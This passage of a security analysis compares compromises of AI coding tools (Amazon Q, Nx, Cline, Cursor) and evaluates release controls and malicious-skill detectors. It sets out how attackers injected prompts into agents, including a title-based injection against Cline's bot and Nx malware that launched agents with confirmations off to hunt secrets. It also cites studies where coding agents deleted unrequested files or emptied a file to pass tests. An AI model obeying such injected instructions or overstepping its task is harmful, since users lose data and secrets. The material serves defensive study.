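A developer then asks the agent to convert a customer list to a new format. The folder holds the program, the new list, a scratch file the agent made, and customers-2023.csv, the only copy of an older list. Under the first instruction, the agent should delete only the scratch file. Under the second, it might also delete the older list, because nothing in the program uses it.

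A reviewer would see one sentence about housekeeping replace another, and in a hurry might think the edit only improved the style. A careful reviewer would notice that the agent now decides what the project needs, and would ask for the old wording back. But even a careful reviewer couldn't tell from the new sentence whether its author was malicious or careless.

A keyword scanner would find "delete" in both versions. If it flags that word, it has been flagging the harmless version all along, and somebody has probably turned off the alert. If it flags only explicit shell commands, it will pass both versions.

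A behavioural test would run the agent on a disposable copy of the folder and compare the files before and after. It could catch the change, but only if the folder contained something like the older list and the model deleted it during the test. Suppose the model does so in one run out of five. A single run would miss the problem 80% of the time, and ten independent runs would all miss it with a probability of

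0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11,

or about 11%.

Real agents do respond differently to the same prompt. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents the same casual request to tidy a folder of five files, two of which were rubbish. Each agent kept a different set of files, and three of the four deleted a backup containing the only copy of some production credentials.

They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on pairs of requests that differed only in whether they stated what the agent was allowed to do. Removing that statement raised the rate of overstepping from 0.0% to 17.1%. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the program around the model. Testing only the prompt and the model could therefore give the wrong answer about how the finished product behaves.

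Checking that the agent completes its task isn't enough either. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for small, innocent changes to coding tasks that led agents to cause damage. One task was to merge two files with a script, and the change required that running the script again not add the same content twice. The agent met this requirement by emptying the second file. On 150 such tasks, recent agents passed the original tests 95% of the time, but they passed without causing the damage in question only 37% of the time. Chen and colleagues chose tasks on which other models had already gone wrong, so the damage rate in everyday work is probably much lower.

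### How developers change and test prompts

Reviewers often get little explanation of a prompt change. Tafreshipour and colleagues collected 1,262 changes from 243 open-source repositories and found that only 21.9% of the commit messages mentioned the prompt. Most of those were as vague as "Update prompts". They also tried to check whether documented changes had worked as intended, but only 7 of 101 projects had suitable tests or example inputs.

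Those changes date from August 2024 or earlier. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) studied 1,886 releases of five coding agents and recorded what each release sent to its model along with the user's request. For the four agents with public source code, they traced changes in this text to 496 pull requests and separate commits. Of these, 90% gave a reason, but only 48% explained why the text itself had changed. The others that gave a reason explained only the accompanying code, such as a new feature. Safety was a stated reason in only 13 of the pull requests and commits.

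Commits made without a pull request had the poorest explanations. The researchers found no stated reason for 38% of them, compared with 7% of the pull requests. Poorly explained commits are therefore common enough that one would not necessarily reveal an intruder.

Reviewers can also easily look in the wrong place. The text usually called the system prompt made up only 13% of what a recent version of Claude Code sent to its model. Most of the rest described the tools the agent could use, and those descriptions contained instructions too. Paixão and colleagues also point out that a one-line code change can switch an agent to a different prompt file without editing either file. The downloader in the Amazon case posed a similar problem for reviewers.

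Developers have mostly tested the more predictable parts of these programs. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, examined 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications. Prompts appeared in about 1% of the tests, while tools and workflows took up more than 70% of the testing effort. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes a coding agent with over 300 tests, none of which measured how well it did representative coding work. Some releases passed the project's checks even though they made the agent less effective or more expensive to run.

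*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) gives examples of projects that test for hostile instructions, but finds such tests much less systematic than conventional ones. *PromptPex* (2025) presents a tool that infers from a prompt what the output should be like and then generates test cases. These tests can reveal that a model does not follow the prompt, but because they are based on the prompt, they are unlikely to reveal that the prompt's instructions are wrong.

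### Scanning for malicious instructions

Most research on detecting malicious instructions concerns agent skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task. Users download skills from public hubs, much as they get extensions from the Visual Studio Marketplace. The main instructions are in a plain text file. According to *SkillGate* (2026), this lets malicious instructions get past scanners designed for source code. In *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious skills on public sites, 84.2% of the vulnerabilities were in that file.

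In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. Some detectors used only fixed rules, and others used a language model (Qwen3.6 or GPT-5.4). The table shows selected results.

| Detector | Method | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub-Mod | Fixed rules | 7.4% | 0.0% |
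| skillscan-security | Fixed rules | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| skill-scanner | Fixed rules | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner | Fixed rules and Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-vetter | GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% |

The skill-vetter detector with Qwen3.6 had the best overall balance. Language models helped most with attacks written in plain language. On one collection of these attacks, Yang and colleagues added Qwen3.6 to two detectors that had used only fixed rules. The share of malicious skills caught rose from 7.5% to 96.8% for one detector and from 11.8% to 64.5% for the other.

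Even so, in 151 of its 177 misses across three language models, skill-vetter recognised the malicious instruction but let it through. The most common reason, in 92 cases, was that the skill contained no executable code to carry out the instruction. A reviewer that treats prompts as code should not make this mistake, because the agent itself can carry out an instruction or persuade the user to do so.

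Detection rates also depend heavily on the test set. Guo and colleagues tested detectors on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. The strongest specialised detector caught 98.4% of the attacks written as code but did far worse on malicious instructions. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports a detector that caught 92.59% of 270 malicious skills and flagged none of 270 benign ones. But the benign skills were artificial, and real ones would be a harder test, according to the paper.

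False alarms are a serious problem because malicious skills are rare. Yang and colleagues cite a survey of 98,380 public skills that classed 157 as malicious. If skill-vetter's error rates with Qwen3.6 held for that collection, it would catch

157 × 0.93 ≈ 146 malicious skills

and wrongly flag

98,223 × 0.063 ≈ 6,188 benign ones.

That is about 42 false alarms for every malicious skill it found. The true ratio could be quite different, because when Yang and colleagues rechecked the 157, they confirmed only 95 as malicious. *SkillScreen* (2026) also found that benign skills from unfamiliar sources sharply increased false alarms for every trained detector. A company that checks only its own prompt changes would have far fewer alarms and could probably have someone read each flagged change.

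Many false alarms come from ordinary work with passwords and access keys. One detector in Yang and colleagues' study blocked a phone-call skill because it sent its access key to the service that had issued the key. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) also attributes many false alarms to harmless instructions about security and secrets. An assistant for Amazon's cloud would need many such instructions, so its legitimate prompts might well trigger the same alarms.

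Running a suspicious skill does not always lead to the right verdict. In one case in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a benign skill scored 27.5 in a sandbox, below the threshold of 35 for malicious behaviour, but the detector combined this result with other evidence and labelled the skill malware, with a score of 92. Repeating a check can also change the verdict. Over three identical runs, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 gave inconsistent verdicts on 33.3% of the skills in one collection and 2.5% in another.

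### Did it matter that the wiper was a prompt?

Security specialists disagreed about whether AI mattered in the Amazon compromise. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, told ReversingLabs that the problem was the infrastructure around the AI, particularly the badly scoped GitHub token, rather than the AI itself. Moore, of Chainguard, told The Stack, "AI wasn't the problem. It was the bait." On this view, anyone with the same write access could have shipped an ordinary wiper.

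The code got into the release through token theft and a downloader, neither of which depended on a language model. An ordinary wiper would probably have been more reliable than the prompt, since it would not have needed the Q CLI or a model that followed the prompt's instructions.

Others gave AI a larger role. Satyam Sinha, the chief executive of the AI security company Acuvity, told ReversingLabs that compromising agents with broad access can turn them into powerful tools for large-scale attacks. Mastrogiacomo similarly said that an agent with tools inherits the identity and permissions of the environment it runs in. Both are correct, but an ordinary VS Code extension also has the user's permissions, so access alone does not explain what the prompt added.

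Diana Kelley, chief information security officer of Noma Security, cited the case as evidence that prompt injection is a real danger. She referred to indirect prompt injection, in which an agent picks up hostile instructions from material it reads, such as a web page. That does not describe this attack well, because the injected code was meant to pass the wiper prompt directly to the agent as if the user had typed it.

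The strongest argument that AI mattered in this attack is that a prompt can adapt to each machine. The wiper prompt left the agent to find each machine's cloud accounts and work out the right commands. An ordinary program could do this too, but its author would have to write or find code for many Amazon services. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) also argues that natural language lets people create malicious skills without deep technical knowledge. This intruder was skilled enough to alter Amazon's packaging script, so the prompt may have served more to save work than to make up for a lack of skill. How well the agent would have adapted is unknown, because the prompt never reached it.

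A prompt can also avoid the suspicious strings that scanners look for, and the poor results of some rule-based detectors suggest that this helps attackers. The Amazon case is weak evidence for this because the wiper prompt named destructive commands outright. The attacker kept it from reviewers by using a stolen token and a downloader, which would have worked equally well for a conventional wiper.

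## What did later compromises of AI coding tools repeat or change?

In the fifteen months after the Amazon compromise, attackers used stolen credentials to distribute unauthorised code under the names of three other developer tools. Attackers did this with the build tool Nx in August 2025 and the AI coding assistant Cline in February 2026. In October 2026, attackers planted a fake copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. No reviewer approved the malicious code in any of these cases, but the attackers gained access in different ways, and AI played a different part each time.

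### Nx: a token taken through a pull request's title

Nx is an open-source tool that helps developers build and test large projects. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several of its packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software. Nx was being installed about six million times a week, according to the project's post-mortem, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025).

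The attackers got in through an automated workflow that checked pull request titles. The workflow copied each title into a shell command without making it safe, so any commands in the title would run. GitHub normally gives a stranger's pull request few permissions, but Nx had chosen a setting that ran this workflow with the permissions of its own repository. The workflow's token could also write to the repository. GitHub had granted write access by default until February 2023, when it changed the default for new repositories but not for existing ones.

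With that token, the attackers added a branch containing a malicious script and triggered Nx's publishing workflow on it. The workflow had access to a second token, which allowed its holder to publish Nx packages on npm, and the script sent this token to the attackers. As at Amazon, the project only had to run the pull request, not merge it.

*Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, a timeline from the software-security company Safety, reports that Nx introduced the flawed workflow on 21 August and that the security researcher Adnan Khan publicly pointed out the flaw about six hours later. Nx reverted the change the next day. But an outdated branch still had a copy of the workflow, and the attackers aimed their pull request at that branch, according to DevOps.com's *Malicious Nx packages used in two waves of supply chain attack*. They took the npm token on 24 August. No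 public evidence shows whether they learned of the flaw from Khan's post.

The malicious packages lacked a provenance attestation, a signed statement of the source and build run that produced a package, so Nx could tell that they had not come from its own pipeline. But npm also installs packages without attestations, so the missing statement did not protect anyone who installed one. Strumpflohner wrote that the packages were available for four hours, while Kurmi (2025) reported just over five in *s1ngularity*, an analysis for the security company StepSecurity.

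Unlike the Amazon wiper, this malware worked. It collected access tokens and other secrets and uploaded them to public repositories it created in the victims' GitHub accounts. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked this way. Two days later, someone used the stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 of these, while GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack inside the credential leak* (2025) reports 10,767.

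Many victims were slow to replace their tokens or did not know they had to. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub took down the repositories that exposed them. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk.

### How often the AI agents complied

The Nx malware also searched each computer for three AI agents: Claude Code, Google's Gemini and the Q CLI. If it found one, it started the agent with confirmations turned off and prompted it to list files likely to contain secrets. Kurmi called this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools for reconnaissance and theft. The intruder in the Amazon case had tried to use one for destruction about six weeks earlier, but the attempt never reached the agent.

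The lists that the malware uploaded give a rough measure of how often AI agents carried out its instructions. GitGuardian found 366 computers where the malware had targeted an AI tool, and the tool wrote the requested file on 95 of them, or 26%. Wiz reported a similar result, with the AI part of the attack succeeding in under a quarter of cases. The two companies differed more on the share of victims that had an AI tool, which GitGuardian put at 33% and Wiz at roughly 50%.

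Refusals explain only some of the failures. Wiz found that Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests, the Q CLI behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. But almost a quarter of the Gemini runs failed because Gemini was restricted to its working folder by default. Other agents had no credit left or were not set up properly. Many searched only the folder where Nx was installed and listed 14 or 15 harmless files.

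The attackers rewrote their prompt several times in about two hours. In *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, McCarty (2025) identified four versions and ran them on a test computer.

| Version of the prompt | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Search for cryptocurrency wallets and keys | Refused every time | Complied every time |
| A broader search for text files of many kinds, presented as an authorised security test | Complied, listing 181,071 files | Found nothing at first, then about 408,000 files on a second run |
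| A plain search for text and configuration files | Worked in 2 of 10 runs | Failed every time |
| A narrower search that left out source code | Complied, listing 89 files | Wrote the requested file in 2 of 5 runs |

McCarty treated Claude's two successes with the third version as lapses in its safeguards. That is doubtful, because Claude did not refuse in the failed run he described. It searched, found nothing it could reach and wrote an empty list. Results for the second version also conflicted. Claude accepted the claim of an authorised test on McCarty's machine, but Wiz attributed some of the refusals on victims' computers to the phrase "penetration testing". Wiz's larger sample is the better guide to how often agents refused, because McCarty ran most versions only a few times. His tests are more useful for showing how much the wording mattered.

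The AI search added little to what the attackers got. In its sample, Wiz found fewer than 100 unique working secrets among the 20,000 files the agents helped steal. Ordinary code in the same packages had already taken the GitHub and npm tokens, and those tokens made the later attacks possible.

The Nx results are the closest thing to a field test of the wiper prompt, but they don't show how the Q CLI would have responded to it, because listing files is a much less alarming request than deleting them and a company's cloud resources. In McCarty's tests, Claude refused the most openly suspicious version every time, so a model might well have refused the wiper prompt too.

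The Nx malware provides a small clue about Amazon's syntax error. It started the Q CLI with the same two options that Amazon's intruder had used, but its command also included the word "chat". Wiz saw the Q CLI refuse some requests, so the command must have reached the model on at least some computers. This is consistent with the Amazon command having failed because it left out "chat", but doesn't prove it. Wiz found the Q CLI on only about 5% of the Nx victims' computers, though the proportion was probably higher among people who had installed Amazon's extension.

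### Cline: a bot that sorted bug reports

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant, available as an editor extension and a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up a bot on GitHub to read and respond to new bug reports. The bot ran Claude with access to a shell, and anyone with a GitHub account could start it by filing one of these reports. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes this as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

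Khan, who had also flagged the Nx flaw, explained in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) how an attacker could get from the bot to Cline's releases. The project's automation inserted the title of each issue into Claude's prompt. Khan used a title that looked like an error message to ask Claude to install a helper package before continuing. Installing the package immediately ran a script, so Claude had no chance to inspect the harmful code. In a copy of Cline's repository, Claude followed the instruction in every test, though Khan did not say how many he ran. The request looked like routine maintenance, which may be why it worked better than the Nx prompts.

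The bot could not change Cline's source code or read its publishing tokens, but it shared a cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. GitHub stores files in this cache to speed up later jobs. An attacker could fill the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk, which made GitHub discard the genuine files, and then save malicious files under the names that the nightly workflow used. That workflow would load them at about 2 a.m. UTC and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens.

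Cline had separate tokens for its nightly versions, but they gave the same access as the tokens for ordinary releases. The VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, an independent extension registry, link a token to a publisher rather than a single extension. On npm, Cline used the same package for both kinds of release.

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times, but Cline did not act on his report until he published it 39 days later, on 9 February. Cline then removed the bot within half an hour and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. Staff checked npm's management page for the organisation and saw no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one.

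The next day, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working Cline credentials, and he passed the message on. Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked all the old tokens and that users did not need to do anything, but one token still worked. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program.

The release's only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, another AI agent. OpenClaw is legitimate software, but whoever published the release could have included something much worse. Likhith (2026), also of StepSecurity, wrote that the company's monitoring detected the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline published a clean version almost eight hours after the bad one, and OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records that Cline marked the bad version as deprecated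 seven minutes later. By then the bad version had been downloaded about 4,000 times, according to Likhith. The number of people affected was probably smaller, since automated systems also download packages and one developer may download the same package several times.

The npm token may well have come from the bot, but Cline has not identified the thief or dated the theft. Khan found unusual failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February, which suggest that someone had tampered with the cache before he published his findings. Cline's month of silence gave the attacker time, but if the person who tampered with the cache also took the token, Khan's article did not cause the theft.

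Cline's post-mortem is still good. It explains each step of the attack, admits the ignored report and the wrong deletion, and describes how staff compared every release from the exposed period with the source code. Amazon published no comparable check of its earlier releases. Cline's openness came late, however, and anyone who relied on its 11 February assurance would have had false information for six days.

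*Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, an analysis by the software-security company Endor Labs, notes that Cline had set up a safer way to publish on npm before the attack. The attacker bypassed it by using the old token. The safer method did little good while the old one still worked. The same was true at Nx, where the pipeline produced attestations but the attackers published without them.

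### Cursor: a false copy in the marketplace's cache

Cursor, an AI code editor built on VS Code, has its own marketplace, which serves cached copies of extensions from Open VSX. On 29 October 2026, an attacker put malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into that cache. Anthropic had not published them, and they were never on Open VSX.

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, traces the attack through a chain of credentials:

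1. Cursor had given an access key to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran AI models for it. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker obtained it.
2. The key opened a storage area that held records of sessions with Cursor's coding agent, mostly from 2025. Cursor was allowed to use these records for training because the users had not turned on its Privacy Mode.
3. A few of the records contained passwords or keys that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used them to get into some of the online services that Cursor's staff worked with.
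4. Data from Cursor's internal systems included another credential, and this one allowed the attacker to write to the marketplace cache.

The first key was read-only, so Cursor had given Fireworks fairly limited access. That limit did not help much, because some of the files Fireworks could read contained other credentials. Developers often give coding agents logs and configuration files to work on, and a company that keeps the sessions for training also keeps any secrets in them. The Amazon intruder and the Nx attackers had to extract a token from a running job, whereas here the credentials were already stored in an archive.

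The false extension tried to open a lasting back door through SSH, the standard system for logging in to a computer remotely. Cursor wrote in its first announcement, *Security notice*, that errors in the malicious code would make this fail unless the user had started Cursor with administrator rights. The code still installed the attacker's login key, sent details of the computer to the attacker's server and set up background programs that survived the extension's removal. A syntax error had made the malicious code in Amazon's extension inert, but the errors in this code only limited the damage.

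The copies were available for just over 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor put the number of users at 5,000 or fewer, based on requests for the altered versions that day. This is a much better measure of exposure than Amazon has provided for version 1.84.0, but Cursor has not published how many computers ran the code.

Cursor warned users within about a day and gave them commands to check whether they were affected and scripts to clean up their computers. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company later had to extend the warning to a second version of the extension. In its account of 13 November, Cursor was unusually open about its own part in the breach, but it did not date the theft of the first key or say when its monitoring detected the intruder. Its numbered account lists that detection before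 the attack on the marketplace. If the events happened in that order, Cursor was already revoking credentials when the attacker used one it had not yet revoked.

### The four compromises compared

| | Amazon Q, July 2025 | Nx, August 2025 | Cline, February 2026 | Cursor, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point of entry | Code in a pull request, run by a test service | Commands in a pull request's title | Probably a prompt in a bug report, read by an AI bot | A key exposed by a supplier |
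| Credential taken | GitHub token with write access | GitHub token with write access, then an npm publishing token | npm publishing token | A series of credentials, the last giving access to the marketplace cache |
| Stage corrupted | Source | Publishing | Publishing | Distribution |
| Role of AI | Intended to carry out the damage | Searched for files to steal | Probably gave the attacker a way in | Stored agent sessions contained credentials |
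| Payload | Wiper prompt, which never reached the agent | Working theft of secrets | Installation of a legitimate AI agent | Back door, mostly prevented by errors |
| Exposure | About 31 hours before a clean release; number of users not published | Four to five hours; secrets of over 1,700 users leaked | About eight hours; about 4,000 downloads | About 11 hours; at most 5,000 users |
| Disclosure | First notice almost five days after the fix, and misleading; later corrected | Public advisory and a detailed post-mortem | Private report ignored and a false assurance, then a detailed post-mortem | Warning within about a day; fuller account two weeks later, with some dates missing |

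All four attackers benefited from credentials that had too much power or stayed valid for too long. The tokens at Amazon and Nx could change source code, even though the jobs that held them only needed to check a pull request. Cline's nightly token could publish an ordinary release, and it still worked eight days after Cline thought it had deleted the token. At Cursor, the age of the stored sessions suggests that some credentials had been valid for many months. The first Cursor key is a partial exception because its permissions were narrow, and the problem was what it could read.

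In the Amazon, Nx and Cline cases, a project automatically processed something that any stranger could submit. Amazon's project processed code, Nx's processed a line of text, and Cline's probably did too. Wiz's takeover of another Amazon repository in August 2025 also started with a stranger's pull request. The Cursor attack did not start that way, so a company could have suffered that kind of attack even if it had closed its build system to outsiders.

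The stage that the attackers corrupted also greatly affected who could have noticed. In Amazon's case, the downloader was in the public source code for four days before the release. The source code that Nx and Cline used for their releases was clean, so inspecting it would have found nothing. Anthropic could not have changed what Cursor's users downloaded, even by reviewing every line of its extension and checking every package it published.

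None of the payloads that did harm needed AI. AI mattered most in the Cline compromise, because the bot gave strangers shell access that the project would hardly have offered otherwise. The attacker still needed an ordinary weakness in the cache and a token that was too powerful. Khan and Cline both wrote that the individual techniques were already known and that combining them created the danger.

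These three cases were chosen because they resemble Amazon's, so they cannot show how common such attacks are, how often they succeed or whether AI tools are more at risk than other software. All three attackers got unauthorised code to users, and the companies then made the details public. Failed attempts usually get much less attention. The monitoring software company Datadog (2026) described one such campaign, in which an AI agent called hackerbot-claw sent malicious issues and pull requests to two of the company's public repositories, and wrote that its existing defences had worked. Datadog receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, including those from its own staff. There is no public count of how many projects face similar attempts or how many stop the attacker.

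## Which release controls would have stopped the wiper prompt?

A read-only token would have stopped the wiper prompt at the earliest point and with little effort. The intruder could still have stolen the token from a test build, but could not have used it to change the repository. Requiring two people to approve every change to the main branch would probably have worked too, if the stolen token's account was not exempt. Stopping the prompt with later controls would have been harder, because it was never on the main branch and was added to the product only during the production build.

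SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public framework that grades how well a project protects its software from tampering. The current version, 1.2, separately grades how changes get into a repository (the Source track) and how a build service turns the repository into a package (the Build track).

| Level | Source | Build |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The project uses version control | A record shows how the package was built |
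| 2 | Nobody can rewrite the history, and the host issues a signed record of each change | A hosted build service generates and signs the record |
| 3 | The host enforces the project's own rules on protected branches | Builds cannot affect one another or reach the signing key |
| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change | No such level |

SLSA (2025) added the source levels in November 2025, four months after the attack, so Amazon could not have used them. But GitHub's branch protection rules already existed in July.

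### Before the commit

The theft began when CodeBuild ran an outside contributor's code. CodeBuild's approval gate now holds such builds until a maintainer approves them. This would have prevented the theft unless the maintainer approved the malicious version. Outside contributors would wait longer for test results, and maintainers would have to read code before knowing whether it works.

Any release check will miss some bad builds, so the token inside the build should give an attacker as little access as possible. AWS advised CodeBuild customers to revoke write permissions "unless absolutely necessary". A project that automates its releases needs a token with write access, but it can keep that token in a separate job that never runs outsiders' code. This requires some extra setup and more tokens to track. The restrictions also tend to loosen over time, because people add permissions to fix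 broken jobs and forget to remove them.

Speaking to The Stack, Moore, of Chainguard, recommended short-lived credentials and called long-lived tokens "liabilities waiting to be discovered, leaked and misused". If the hacker's dates are right, the sabotage came about two weeks after the theft, so a one-hour token would have expired by then. But the intruder could have repeated the theft on 13 July and used the new token at once. In Zenity Labs' timeline, there are only 49 minutes between the creation of the "stability" tag and the downloader's commit.

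Attackers have since worked this fast. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes an attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, on 11 May 2026. The attackers' code ran inside TanStack's release workflow, took a short-lived token from memory and published 84 malicious package files. Some developers pointed out in InfoQ (2026) that a compromised workflow can issue itself publishing credentials for every package tied to the repository. A short token lifetime therefore helps most against attackers who wait to use a stolen token, and limiting what the token can do is the better protection.

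The next control is the protected main branch. Under SLSA source level 4, the repository's host would have rejected the commit that added the downloader, because no second person had approved it. The intruder would have had to open a pull request, and most reviewers would probably have questioned the change to the packaging script. SLSA does not guarantee this, since it lists reviewers who are tricked or who approve without reading as threats it does not address.

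Automated accounts are the usual way around such a rule. SLSA's source requirements let an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review, but only if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. An account whose token a stranger could take from a test build does not qualify. SLSA's list of threats is stricter and recommends two-person review even for robots' changes.

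If the stolen token's account had review rights and the project required only one approval, the intruder could also have opened a pull request as lkmanka58 and approved it with the token. Level 4 prevents this by requiring two different trusted people to approve an outsider's change, and automated accounts don't count. But someone holding a token with administrator rights could switch the rule off, push the change and switch the rule back on, so branch protection depends on limiting the token's permissions. The hacker claimed to have "admin" credentials, but AWS confirmed only write access.

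Level 4 takes a second engineer's time on every change, including routine ones. That seems reasonable for an extension that can run commands on its users' computers.

### During the build

The downloader fetched the prompt through a tag that someone had probably moved. Source level 2 requires a project to stop anyone from moving or deleting its tags, but this would hardly have slowed the intruder, who could have created a new tag after committing the prompt. Level 2 would have helped investigators more, because it also requires the host to record who changed each branch or tag, when, and which commit it then pointed to. That record would have answered Bargury's question about who was behind the "stability" tag.

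A written rule against downloading source files during packaging would not have helped either, because the intruder rewrote the packaging script. The build service has to enforce the rule. Amazon could download the project's libraries first, check them against a reviewed list of hashes, and then package the extension on a machine with no network access. The intruder's script could not have downloaded anything on such a machine. Projects that legitimately download files during packaging would need some rework. The setting that cuts off the network must also be one that repository editors cannot change, or an intruder could turn the network back on.

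Even with the network cut off, the intruder could have put the altered startup file directly on the main branch. The prompt would then have been in the public source code for four days, where a reviewer or a search could have found it.

Amazon could also have tested the same package that it released. The downloader ran only in production builds, so ordinary tests used the clean startup file. Testing the production package would have run the injected code, but the tests might still have passed because the extension started normally after the command failed. Testing the released package therefore helps only if something also checks for injected code. An attacker could also keep the code from running during tests by choosing a different trigger, such as a date after the tests have finished.

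### What a provenance attestation would have certified

A provenance attestation for version 1.84.0 would have correctly listed the aws-toolkit-vscode repository, the commit that Amazon built, the build service and the hash of the finished package. The downloader was in the official repository, on the official branch, and Amazon's own pipeline ran it. Anyone who checked the attestation would have had good evidence that the malicious package came from Amazon.

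A higher build level would not have changed this. Build level 3 protects a build from other builds and keeps the signing key away from the project's code. As far as anyone knows, nothing interfered with Amazon's production build from outside. The build ran the instructions in the repository, which the intruder had already altered.

The malicious TanStack packages also had valid attestations, but for a different reason. The attackers corrupted the build by planting files in a cache that the release workflow later used. Several reports put the attestations at build level 3, but according to SLSA, npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, and a true level 3 build service would have blocked the cache attack. Such a service would have addressed TanStack's problem, but Amazon needed better control of its source.

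A source attestation could have filled the gap. This is a signed record from the repository's host of how each change was added, including whether the required reviews took place. Amazon could have configured its pipeline to publish only if every commit since version 1.83.0 had proof of review by two people. The downloader's commit would have had no such proof. However, attestations can block a release only if someone sets up a check to verify them.

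SLSA also recommends independent rebuilding, in which a second party builds the same source on its own machines and compares the result with the published package. In this case, a faithful rebuild with the production setting on and the network available would have run the same downloader, fetched the same file and very likely matched the published package. A rebuild without network access would have failed or produced a different startup file, and either result should have prompted questions.

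SLSA version 1.2 does not yet cover files that a build brings in from elsewhere. SLSA's *Current activities* describes draft levels for dependencies, under which a project would record each one it takes in. Those levels might still not have covered the wiper prompt, because SLSA's *Tracks* says they concern third-party dependencies, and the file containing the prompt came from Amazon's own repository.

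### Before publication

Comparing finished packages can be informative, as Cline showed after its own compromise. All but one of the files in the bad release were byte-for-byte identical to those in the previous version.

Amazon's case would have been harder because an ordinary release changes a lot of code, and the injected function would have been one difference among many. Comparing the packaged startup file with one compiled from the main branch would have narrowed the search, provided that Amazon compiled the second file with a separate, trusted script. The main difficulty is making builds consistent enough that a mismatch is worth investigating, because people stop reading the differences if every release produces fifty harmless ones.

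Microsoft's publishing tool can package an extension without uploading it, so a person could inspect the file and approve it before release. But an approver who saw only a version number and passed tests would have approved 1.84.0. The approval screen would need to show changes to build scripts and any packaged file that did not match the source. The approver should also use an account that the release automation cannot control.

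A sandboxed run was probably the best chance to catch the prompt this late. A log of every program the extension tried to start would have recorded the attempt to launch the Q CLI, even if the CLI wasn't installed and despite the faulty command. Amazon could have compared this log with the one for version 1.83.0 and asked why the extension had begun launching an agent at startup.

This kind of recording is practical. *Developers Are Victims Too* (2024) scanned 52,880 VS Code extensions, then ran the suspicious ones in a modified editor that logged their behaviour. By June 2025, Microsoft was also running incoming extensions in a sandbox, and security engineers reviewed the packages it flagged (*Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace*, 2025). Microsoft has to look for behaviour that would be suspicious in any extension, but Amazon knows which programs its own extension is supposed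 to start. Malicious code can still evade the test by waiting a few days or checking whether it is in a sandbox.

A staged rollout limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. One developer quoted by InfoQ suggested sending an update to 5% of users immediately, another 10% a couple of hours later, and the rest over several days. Amazon replaced version 1.84.0 after about 31 hours, so a schedule like that would have kept it off most computers. The first group would still have been exposed to a working wiper, and because this one was broken, they would have had no problem to report. Urgent security fixes would also need a faster route, which an attacker might use.

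### Controls for prompts and agents

Amazon lacked a way to stop the build from including a prompt that nobody had approved. Developers often recommend keeping prompts under version control, but that did not stop the wiper prompt, which was in a commit that anyone could look up the whole time. A company could keep a list of approved prompts, name an owner for each, and have the build fail if the package contains an instruction from anywhere else. This check is easy for prompts in their own files and much harder for a sentence buried in a line of code, where the intruder put the wiper prompt.

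Named owners also help only if the review rules treat prompts as code. SLSA warns about projects that require two reviewers for everything except documentation, and gives the example of malicious code in a file named help.md. Many AI tools keep their instructions in Markdown files like this one, so the exemption could let one person change an agent's behaviour without review.

For an agent like the Q CLI, a behavioural test needs a disposable cloud account with decoy resources as well as a disposable computer. Source level 3 would let a company make passing such tests a condition of changing the main branch, although SLSA does not mention prompt tests specifically. The expense comes from repetition. If a bad prompt causes harm in a fraction *p* of runs, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

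n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p).

To have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once, the team would need 14 test runs if the prompt causes harm in one run out of five, and 299 if it does so in one out of a hundred. The team would have to repeat these runs for each model the product supports.

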